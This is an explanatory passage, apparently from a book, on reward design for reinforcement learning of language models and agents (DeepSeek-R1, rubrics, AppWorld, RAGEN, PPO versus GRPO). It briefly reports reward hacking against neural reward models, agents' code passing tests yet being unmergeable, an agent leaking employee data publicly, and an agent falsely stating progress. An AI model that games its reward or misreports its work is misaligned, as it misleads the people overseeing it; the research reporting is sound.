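*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained with GRPO. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek did not first train it on demonstrations of reasoning, because the company suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

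The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer and returned 1 or 0. For a programming problem, the program ran the model's code on a set of tests. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two tags, separate from the answer. Neither reward graded the reasoning itself.

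DeepSeek chose problems with answers that could be checked reliably. The reasoning data for its models included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. Multiple-choice questions are easy to check, but a model that guesses among four options gets the full reward a quarter of the time, and the reward also reinforces whatever reasoning led to the guess.

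Even contest problems don't always come with usable tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two contest websites that don't publish their tests, so it had a language model write programs to generate test inputs. It then used correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that exposed known incorrect solutions.

On the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores were well above the human participants' average. In January 2025, the best comparable result was 79.2%, from OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 77.9% nearly matched that, using a reward based only on the answer and its format.

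The starting score of 15.6% was high enough for this to work. If a model solves a problem that often, 16 attempts include at least one success 93% of the time. DeepSeek had first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their AIME scores didn't meaningfully improve, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer.

A model's earlier training seems to matter as well as its size. The same paper reports a success with another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which was already specialized in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

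Like GLAM and TWOSOME, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on an environment reward, but nothing outside the model changes between the question and the final answer. If the model writes "let me check this by substitution", it has to do the substitution itself. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't use a calculator or a search engine. An agent in TWOSOME's kitchen finds out immediately when it tries to use an occupied cutting board, while a mistake in a calculation goes uncorrected until the model notices it.

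The lack of outside dynamics makes several of the conditions easy to meet. The trainer can start again by asking the same question, and a wrong answer does no damage. These conditions are harder to meet in software repair. DeepSeek says that long evaluation times kept it from applying large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering, and the results reflect this. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, DeepSeek-R1's rating in programming contests rose from 1134 to 2029. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, its score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%.

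One way to shorten the wait is to predict the final reward while the attempt is still running. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) does this for coding agents. It has a language model compare several continuations of the same unfinished attempt and write criteria based on concrete differences, such as which files each one changed. But this means relying on a learned model again, and that model can be wrong.

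### Why DeepSeek refused neural reward models for reasoning

DeepSeek observed that during large-scale reinforcement learning, policies learn to exploit neural reward models, whether those models score a finished answer or each step. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training process.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models, which score each step of an answer, and gives three reasons why they didn't work well in training. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since models do this unreliably and human labeling doesn't scale. And the policy inevitably learns to exploit the scores. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for picking the best of several finished answers, where the policy isn't being trained on their scores.

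However, whether the grader has a known correct answer matters more than whether it is a program or a neural network. *DeepSeek-R1* also recommends having a language model compare an answer with a known correct one, and reports that this resists reward hacking about as well as rules do. The method works best when the answer is a phrase or a sentence. The known answer leaves little room for subjective judgment, whereas a reward model that scores an essay has no such answer to compare it with.

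### Preference rewards in the last stage

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its output was unpleasant to read, mixing English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. No program can check whether an essay is good, so DeepSeek brought back preference-based rewards for the second model, DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 from a base model in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the programming score. DeepSeek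 accepted the lower score because people prefer readable text.

In the second round of reinforcement learning, the reward depended on the type of prompt. Mathematics, programming and logic problems kept their rule-based rewards. Other prompts got a score from one of two reward models:

- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of replies and scored only the final answer, so that it interfered as little as possible with the reasoning.
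- The safety model learned from replies to 106,000 prompts, each labeled safe or unsafe, and scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

The 66,000 comparisons came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than people. The model judged each pair four times, with the order of the replies randomized, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected replies similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favor long ones. The helpfulness model was meant to capture human preferences, but it directly learned DeepSeek-V3's idea of them, guided by written instructions to value helpful, relevant and concise answers.

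The second round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400. When it used them for more steps, it saw signs of reward hacking: the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. That was a good reason to stop early, but it is weaker evidence than the over-optimization curves of Gao and colleagues, who tracked the quality of the same replies that the reward model scored. A drop in programming skill doesn't show that the replies became less helpful, and the model might have lost some of that skill by training on other things.

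The scores after each stage show that the two kinds of reward worked differently. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often a language model judge prefers the model's replies to a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 after the first examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
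| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After the last stage | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Rule-based rewards raised the AIME score by 15 points and did little for the other two benchmarks. The last stage raised those two and did little for AIME. Part of the gain on ArenaHard may come from how DeepSeek built the reward model, though, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. Human votes are a better test. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies without knowing which model wrote them, DeepSeek-R1 tied for first place in a style-corrected ranking a week after its release.

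### Code that passes its tests

Software repair seems to meet the first condition easily, since most projects have tests. But tests check behavior, and maintainers also care whether the code is readable, secure and efficient. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists these goals alongside correctness and calls reward design a central challenge for the field.

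METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR corrected for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

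The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. METR also notes that the agents got only one try, while a human developer could have revised the code after feedback. But training rewards the single try, so if half of the rewarded attempts contain code a maintainer would reject, the model learns to write more of it.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they can also reject a different solution that works equally well. A failed check is therefore not always trustworthy, and a developer who trains on such tests penalizes some good code as well as rewarding some bad code.

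### Rubrics for software agents

A rubric is a list of written criteria that a language model uses to grade an attempt. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used rubrics alongside test results to train a software agent. The final tests don't grade individual steps, so the researchers used rubrics to discourage careless ones, such as opening files that don't exist, and encourage useful ones, such as reproducing the bug.

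They wrote four rubrics, each with a quarter of the weight:

- Does the agent follow a sensible workflow, including reproducing the bug and running tests?
- Does the action bring new information?
- Does the agent use what it has already learned to plan its next steps?
- Does it avoid careless errors and loops?

At each step, the agent proposed several actions. Another language model, the grader, could see the correct fix and scored each action from 0 to 4 on every rubric. The agent carried out the action with the best total. The grader scored actions before the agent carried any of them out, because running every option would have required many copies of the environment. Huang and colleagues kept an attempt only if the final code passed all tests, and then trained the agent to imitate those attempts. In a second version, the grader compared segments of five or seven steps, including their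 results.

The agent learned from one fixed collection of 500 attempts, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the full sense. The version without rubrics is close to it, because imitating only the successful attempts amounts to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline.

The agent was a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, and the test was SWE-bench Verified.

| How the training attempts were chosen | Bugs fixed | Attempts with an avoidable error | Average turns |
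|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.0% | not given | not given |
| Tests only | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Tests and rubrics, best of 3 actions | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Tests and rubrics, best of 5 actions | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Tests and rubrics, best of 3 seven-step segments | 40.2% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
| Tests and rubrics, best of 3 five-step segments | 40.5% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

All four versions with rubrics did better than tests alone. With 500 bugs, each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the 6-point gain with five actions is fairly convincing, but the 2.7-point gain with three actions is not. The grader also learned from the correct fix which files mattered, so part of the gain may come from that information rather than from the rubrics.

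The grader could fix only 43% of these bugs itself. To test whether it could still help a stronger agent, Huang and colleagues first trained one that fixed 48.0%. Further training on tests alone lowered this to 46.8%, while adding rubrics raised it to 50.6%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the common observation that judging a solution is easier than producing one, especially when the judge has the answer.

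These four rubrics grade how the agent works and don't cover whether the finished code is readable or fits the project. The experiment shows that rubrics can improve an agent's habits and test results, but not that maintainers would accept more of its code.

Other projects use rubrics that assess the code change in more detail. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a language model writes a new rubric for each bug, which can list the functions that should change and the properties that must stay the same. The agent gets a score for its progress as well as its result. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) has an agent explore the repository before it writes the rubric. The grades agreed well with human-written tests and revealed problems that the tests might have missed. Some of the criteria were redundant or required too specific a solution, so the paper recommends that people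 review them.

### Rubrics where there are no tests

Many tasks have no test to add a rubric to. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) divides an instruction into separate requirements, has a language model judge each one, and uses the average as the reward. A response that meets two of three requirements gets 2/3 instead of 0. But incomplete answers now earn some reward, so a model could learn to meet only the easy requirements.

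*DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research agent that searches for information over many steps and writes a long answer with citations. A judge gives the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item of a rubric written for that question, and the weighted score is the reward. The search tools return results for the agent's queries, but they can't measure the quality of its final answer.

A rubric still needs criteria, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) learns them from human preferences. It trains a model to write rubrics, then uses those rubrics to reward a research agent. The agent did better with them than with general rubrics written by people or query-specific ones written by GPT-5. Human preferences can therefore shape the reward for an agent that acts over many steps, as well as for single replies.

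### Recovery from harm

An agent that operates a computer will sometimes do damage. In one example from *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent posts a spreadsheet with sensitive employee data in a public Slack channel instead of the accounting team's private one. It should delete the message, check who still has access and tell the people affected. A program could check whether the message is gone, but it couldn't determine how thorough the agent should be, whom the agent should inform, or whether the agent should ask before acting.

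Li and colleagues write the problem as an optimization with a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in S_{\text{safe}}$$

The final state $s_T$ must be safe, and among the ways to reach a safe state, the agent should choose the one with the highest reward $R$. An environment might be able to check whether $s_T$ is safe, but the reward has to come from people because it represents what they value in a recovery. For the safety check, Li and colleagues simply assume that a reliable detector of harm exists.

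To find out what people value, the researchers had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming experience compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. The researchers drew eight criteria from these explanations, including speed, focus, the risk of new harm and respect for the user's choices. They then collected 1,130 comparisons from 230 people.

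People tended to prefer fast plans aimed at the immediate problem over thorough ones. They gave more weight to communication and respect for the user's choices in mental health settings, and to speed for routing city traffic.

People often chose different plans. The researchers asked a second person to judge 130 of the pairs, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.15. If either plan is equally likely to win, two people agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT's contractors. Li and colleagues see this as a real difference in values rather than a flaw in the data. If they are right, a single reward model can represent only an average that many users would disagree with.

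Li and colleagues trained a small reward model with 600 million parameters on the comparisons. After harm occurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes ten recovery plans, the reward model picks one, and the agent carries it out. This is best-of-$n$ sampling with $n = 10$ rather than reinforcement learning, because the agent's weights never change. They explain that training a policy on such a reward would be impractical, because people would have to judge complete recordings of what an agent did on a computer. Judging a written plan takes much less work, and nobody has to carry out the nine rejected plans.

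To test the method, the researchers built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop where harm has already happened, such as exposed data, lost files or malicious software. The agent has 15 or 50 steps to repair the damage. The desktop responds to each click and can be reset to the same starting state, but the researchers had no program that could score a recovery, so people compared pairs of complete attempts.

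| System | Rating above the agent without a plan | Preferred to that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Another model picks the plan, using the eight criteria | +75 points | 61% |
| The reward model picks the plan | +120 points | 67% |

The ratings work like chess ratings. Both systems were clearly better than the agent alone (p = 0.008 and p = 0.004). Both also gave the agent a written plan, which it otherwise didn't have, so some of the improvement may come from having any plan rather than from choosing a good one.

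The evidence that the reward model beats the written criteria is much weaker. People preferred the reward model's recoveries 56.5% of the time, but when GPT-4.1 judged summaries of the same attempts, it chose the system with the written criteria 60% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two systems is within the margin of error. The dataset is also smaller than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do clearly better than chance, though those models covered a much broader range of prompts.

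The formula for harm recovery, with its constraint and its reward, suggests how a full training run could combine environment reward with learned preferences. A program would check that the system is safe, and a preference model would choose among the safe outcomes. DeepSeek-R1's last stage had already combined the two more simply, by using different kinds of reward for different prompts. It had a reliable check for mathematics problems, even though they don't respond to anything the model does. In BackBench, people still had to judge which repair was better, although the desktop responds to everything the agent does.

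## Software agents with and without a critic: AppWorld and terminal tasks

GLAM and TWOSOME both trained a critic along with the policy. After DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, most open-source projects dropped critics, which take up memory and often predict badly, as Wei and colleagues note. Agents then began to work with code interpreters and terminals, where an attempt can take dozens of commands and a test checks only the final result. How a training method divides credit among the commands matters more in such long episodes.

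### Nine apps and a set of tests

In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained an agent at Apple to use AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. *ProST* (2025) lists them as versions of Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, Splitwise, a phone and a file system. Programs can operate the apps through 457 functions, and a database of 101 tables holds the records of about 100 invented people. As *Position* (2026) points out, an agent that makes a mistake there doesn't spend real money or send real spam.

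In one task, the user owes Alice and Bob money for a trip and wants the agent to pay them through Venmo. The agent writes a few lines of Python to search the user's text messages, and the output shows two people called Alice. One asks about the gym, and the other wants a third of a $330 hotel bill. The agent sends the second Alice $110 and then looks for Bob's message. The agent can't write the whole program in advance, because it only learns the amount and the right recipient from the output.

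The state of this environment consists of the database and any Python variables the agent has defined. Written out as text, the state could fill 30 million tokens, but an attempt uses at most about 32,000, so the agent sees only the parts it looks up.

Each task has unit tests that check whether the final state includes the requested changes and no others, and whether any answer to the user is correct. The reward is the fraction of tests that pass. If the agent pays both Alices when it should pay only one, only a test for unwanted changes catches the mistake. But an agent that does nothing also passes the tests for unwanted changes, so it can still receive some reward. In evaluation, an attempt counts as a success only if it passes every test.

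### LOOP: the other attempts replace the critic

Chen and colleagues' training method is called LOOP, short for leave-one-out PPO. In each iteration, the current model makes six attempts at each of 40 tasks, with up to 40 rounds of code per attempt. The baseline for an attempt is the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. With $K$ attempts, the advantage of attempt $k$ is

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \ne k} R_i$$

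Suppose one attempt passes all the tests, four pass half of them and one passes none. The advantages are +0.6 for the best attempt, 0 for the four in the middle and −0.6 for the worst. Each equals GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, which is 1.2 for six attempts. LOOP then takes several gradient steps on these attempts with PPO's clipped objective. To save time, it stops waiting for slow attempts once 90% have finished and every task has at least four finished attempts.

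RLHF with PPO keeps up to four language models in memory, but LOOP keeps only the policy. Unit tests replace the reward model, and the other attempts at the same task replace the critic. LOOP has no KL penalty, so it doesn't need a reference model.

Chen and colleagues used low-rank adapters to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on only 72 tasks, three variants of each of 24 scenarios. The best run took 42 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

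| Agent | Normal test | Challenge test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 61.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Trained to imitate AppWorld's own solutions | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Trained repeatedly on its own successes | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| PPO with a critic | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |
| LOOP with division by the standard deviation | 61.9% | 39.8% |

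The challenge test includes apps that the agent never used in training. LOOP beat o1 by 9 points on both tests, but its scores come from the best of several trained models. Over three training runs, LOOP averaged 66.4% on the normal test, which halves its lead over o1. The best GRPO variant, which had no KL penalty, averaged 60.2%. Other agents have since caught up with LOOP. An agent built on the smaller Qwen3-14B solved 73% of 521 tasks, according to the public leaderboard results collected in Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*.

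Imitating AppWorld's own solutions badly hurt the agent, which memorized the steps for the training tasks and lost much of its ability to explore. The solutions are programs. Their writers already knew what was in the database, so some of the programs use facts that an agent would have to look up. One replies to a text message with the right list of movies without reading the message.

Much of LOOP's lead over GRPO comes from not dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing lowered the best models' scores by about 9 points, probably because it gives extra weight to tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The version of LOOP that clips each token separately did best. The version that uses a single ratio for the whole attempt reached only 53.3%, because a change in one token's probability could stop the update for the entire attempt.

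The unit tests supplied the reward for PPO with a critic, GRPO and LOOP. Chen and colleagues also used the tests to train a model on preferences without human judges. They paired attempts at the same task, marked the one that passed more tests as preferred, and trained the model on these pairs. This agent solved 59.0% of the normal test.

### A small critic in AppWorld

PPO with a critic came last among the reinforcement learning methods in AppWorld, but its critic, like TWOSOME's, was a small three-layer network that used the policy's internal representation of the text. The critic was trained on 2,400 attempts before the policy started to learn. The mean squared error of its predictions mostly stayed above 0.01, so they were typically off by 0.1 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

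Chen and colleagues also had to set $\lambda$, which determines how much PPO relies on the critic's later predictions. Training diverged quickly with every value below 1 that they tried, including 0.999. Over 10,000 tokens, a $\lambda$ of 0.999 reduces the final reward's direct weight in the first token's advantage to about 0.00005 ($0.999^{10{,}000}$), so that advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions along the way.

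With $\lambda = 1$, the method was more stable but still did worse than LOOP. Chen and colleagues chose a small critic to save memory and time, and they suggest that a better one might have real advantages. Their result is good evidence against adding a small critic to LOOP, but much weaker evidence against critics in general.

### The Echo Trap

LOOP can only learn from a task if some attempts earn more reward than others, and its agent kept trying different approaches. When Chen and colleagues had the trained agent attempt one task 100 times, it succeeded 98 times, with 94 different sequences of calls. They think this variety also kept the agent from memorizing its 72 training tasks.

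Agents can lose this variety. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models in four environments. The models had half a billion parameters in the first three environments and 3 billion in the fourth, a shop.

| Environment | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choose between two arms with names such as "Dragon" and "Phoenix" | One arm always pays 0.15; the other pays 1 a quarter of the time |
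| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target without getting it stuck | +10 for finishing, +1 for a box on a target, −1 for a box off target, −0.1 per move |
| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | +1 for reaching the goal |
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a description | Depends on the purchase |

In a poster, Wang and colleagues describe this kind of training as needing neither human preference data nor a reward model. The model received a penalty of 0.1 for giving its answer in the wrong format.

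In the bandit task, the untrained model gave varied reasons for its choice, such as the strength of dragons or the creativity of the phoenix. After 150 updates, it wrote almost the same sentence every time, "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", and gave no reason. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. A phrase that happens to earn a reward becomes more common, so it appears in more of the next batch's successes and is reinforced again.

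As the attempts become more alike, so do their rewards, and the training signal disappears or becomes misleading. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a Sokoban puzzle fail with a total of −0.5 and the other fails with −0.6 because it made one more move. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of about −3.9. A single failure among 15 successes would get the same advantage, even though the extra move hardly matters.

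When the researchers trained with PPO in Frozen Lake, a sharp drop in the spread of rewards gave an early warning of collapse. The drop came at update 40, while performance was still close to its best. At update 90, the average reward collapsed and the size of the gradient shot up. The model rarely recovered after that.

PPO's critic delayed the collapse in the bandit task and Sokoban, where PPO also scored higher than GRPO. GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. From the same position, the agent can reach the goal or fall into a hole by luck, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes the position's value too hard for the critic to estimate. In WebShop both methods worked, probably because the model was already fairly good at shopping.

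### Keeping the attempts different

The main remedy in *RAGEN* is to train only on starting positions where the rewards vary most. With PPO in Frozen Lake, keeping the most varied 75% delayed the collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the run. This filtering helped GRPO less. Wang and colleagues settled on keeping 25%, but warn that this may be too strict for other tasks.

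Removing the KL penalty and raising PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 both delayed the collapse and raised the best scores. The lower limit stayed at 0.8. With the higher upper limit, the probability of a rare action that works can rise further in a single batch. Training also went better when the model made new attempts for every update instead of reusing old ones for five or ten updates.

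Even with stable training, the agents performed poorly. The improved method reached 20.3% in Sokoban and 21.8% in Frozen Lake, while a model trained to imitate solutions found by a search program reached 74.6% and 23%. Imitation had worked very badly in AppWorld. The difference is likely because the Sokoban agent sees the whole puzzle, which determines the solution, whereas an AppWorld solution may depend on facts the agent hasn't looked up yet.

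A follow-up, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), found that reasoning can also become repetitive in a less visible way, a problem termed template collapse. The model varies its wording for each task but reasons in much the same way about every task. The usual check, which measures how random the model's output is, misses this. The researchers instead tested whether they could match a piece of reasoning to its task by computing how probable it was under each prompt in the batch. The best version of this measure had a correlation of 0.39 with task performance across training runs, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the measures of randomness.

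They explain the problem with a bound on the gradient. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, the part of the gradient that comes from a task $x$ satisfies

$$\|g(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)$ is the variance of the rewards for that task and $C$ depends on the policy. When attempts earn similar rewards, the task has little influence on the update. The KL penalty and the bonus for random output keep the same strength, and they push the model in much the same way whatever the task is. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the shrinking, but it would also magnify chance differences, as in the Sokoban example.

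Here too, filtering out tasks whose attempts earned similar rewards mostly helped. The researchers ranked the tasks in each batch by reward variance and kept the highest-ranked ones that together accounted for 90% of the total variance. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in Frozen Lake. With GRPO, Sokoban improved from 12.1% to 21.1%, but Frozen Lake fell from 70.9% to 67.9%.

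The filter stops helping when outcomes depend mostly on luck. In a version of Frozen Lake where at least 80% of the movement was random, it brought no clear benefit. Rewards still varied, but the differences were weak evidence of which attempt was better.

### One reward for many commands

Even a varied group of attempts doesn't show which command deserves the credit. In one Sokoban attempt from *RAGEN*, the agent wrote that it had reached the target when it hadn't, then planned to push the target instead of the box. It eventually got the box into place and earned a reward, so training reinforced the false statements as well. In Frozen Lake, an agent gave a poor command and succeeded because it slipped the right way.

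A critic can assign credit more finely. The table shows an invented AppWorld attempt in which the agent has to send payment reminders to the user's roommates. The attempt earns a reward of 1, and the average reward for the task is 0.5.

| Command | Critic's prediction beforehand | Advantage with group average | Critic, $\lambda = 1$ | Critic, $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the documentation | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
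| Assumes the roommates are the user's Venmo friends | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Looks up the roommates in the phone app | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Sends the reminders | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

With the group average, the wrong assumption gets as much credit as the lookup that corrected it. With $\lambda = 0$, each command's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction, so the assumption gets a negative advantage even though the attempt succeeded. With $\lambda = 1$, PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the final reward, and the assumption still gets an advantage of +0.5. Over many attempts, the model can still learn to avoid the assumption, because attempts that contain it fail more often.

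A low $\lambda$ gives the most precise credit, but only if the critic's predictions are accurate. If the critic had predicted 0.7 instead of 0.3 after the assumption, training would have reinforced the mistake.

### When the two methods cross

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* compares PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Wei and colleagues examined how closely each method's update aligns with the true gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest. They ignored the update's length because common optimizers largely rescale it.

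An update can miss that direction because of bias or variance. Bias is systematic error, such as the error from relying on an imperfect critic, and collecting more episodes doesn't reduce it. Variance is random error from using a limited number of episodes, and it shrinks as the batch grows. GRPO has little or no bias in direction, but it usually has more variance than PPO with $\lambda$ below 1, which is usually more biased.

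Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true gradient, so that $c = 1$ means perfect agreement. Let $v$ be the variance from a single episode divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of $B$ episodes, the expected cosine is then approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + v/B}}$$

The formula follows from adding random noise to an average update of length 1. The noise averages to zero, so the part of the update along the true gradient stays at $c$. But the noise increases the update's mean squared length to $1 + v/B$, and dividing $c$ by the square root of that gives the cosine.

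Take some invented values: $c = 0.8$ and $v = 500$ for PPO, and $c = 1$ and $v = 2{,}000$ for GRPO.

| Episodes per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 2,167 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 8,192 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which they cross:

$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\, v_{\text{GRPO}} - c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\, v_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\text{PPO}}^2} = \frac{0.64 \times 2{,}000 - 500}{1 - 0.64} \approx 2{,}170$$

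PPO's lower noise matters more below about 2,170 episodes, but beyond that PPO approaches its ceiling of 0.8 while GRPO keeps improving. With a less biased critic ($c = 0.95$), the crossing point would move to about 13,400 episodes.

Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. They estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes. The formula's typical error was 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for HalfCheetah. They didn't test it this way on language models, where the optimizer and slightly outdated episodes weaken the link between direction and progress.

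### Terminal tasks and mathematics

For the terminal tasks, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to run commands in an isolated copy of a computer. Each attempt could last up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. When the agent submitted its work, hidden tests of the computer's final state determined the reward. For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve problems with known answers in a single turn.

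They varied how much PPO relied on its critic by setting $\lambda$ according to the length of the attempt. In a long attempt, the final reward's direct weight in the first token's advantage was almost zero with heavy reliance, about 14% with moderate reliance, and 51% with light reliance. The table gives average scores on two terminal benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Task | Episodes per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
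|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
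| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

On the terminal tasks, where the model scored 18.0 before training, PPO led GRPO by 3 to 6 points with 128 or 512 episodes per update, and GRPO matched it at about 2,000. Each terminal score comes from a single training run. Wei and colleagues tested each trained model eight times, but that doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs. Both versions of PPO led at both 128 and 512 episodes, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger.

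The pattern is the same in mathematics, with three runs per score. PPO was ahead at the smallest batches, and GRPO caught up with the PPO versions that relied less on the critic. GRPO overtook the version that relied on it heavily from 1,024 episodes onwards, as the formula implies for a biased method.

At a small batch size, GRPO also covers fewer tasks than PPO because it needs several attempts at each one. With 128 episodes, GRPO made 16 attempts at each of eight tasks, while PPO made one attempt at each of 128 tasks because the critic supplied the baseline.

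This critic was very different from the one that lost on AppWorld with only 240 attempts per iteration, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Wei and colleagues used a second language model the size of the policy and trained it on 16,000 attempts before they began training the policy. They also gave it the hidden tests and a description of the target state, which the agent couldn't see. In mathematics, giving the critic a worked solution made its predictions much better by the end of an answer but changed the policy's accuracy by less than a point. They didn't repeat that comparison on the terminal tasks.

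### The cost of a critic

A larger batch takes more computing time, so Wei and colleagues also compared the methods on that measure. With moderate reliance on the critic and 128 episodes per update, PPO scored 33.8 on the terminal tasks after an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 episodes per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9.

These estimates leave out about 50 GPU-hours of critic training that all the PPO runs shared. A developer training only one agent would have to add those hours, but PPO would still need less than half of GRPO's total. At 2,048 episodes per update, however, GRPO reached the same level as PPO with 18 to 29% less computing time.

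### Why longer tasks favor a critic

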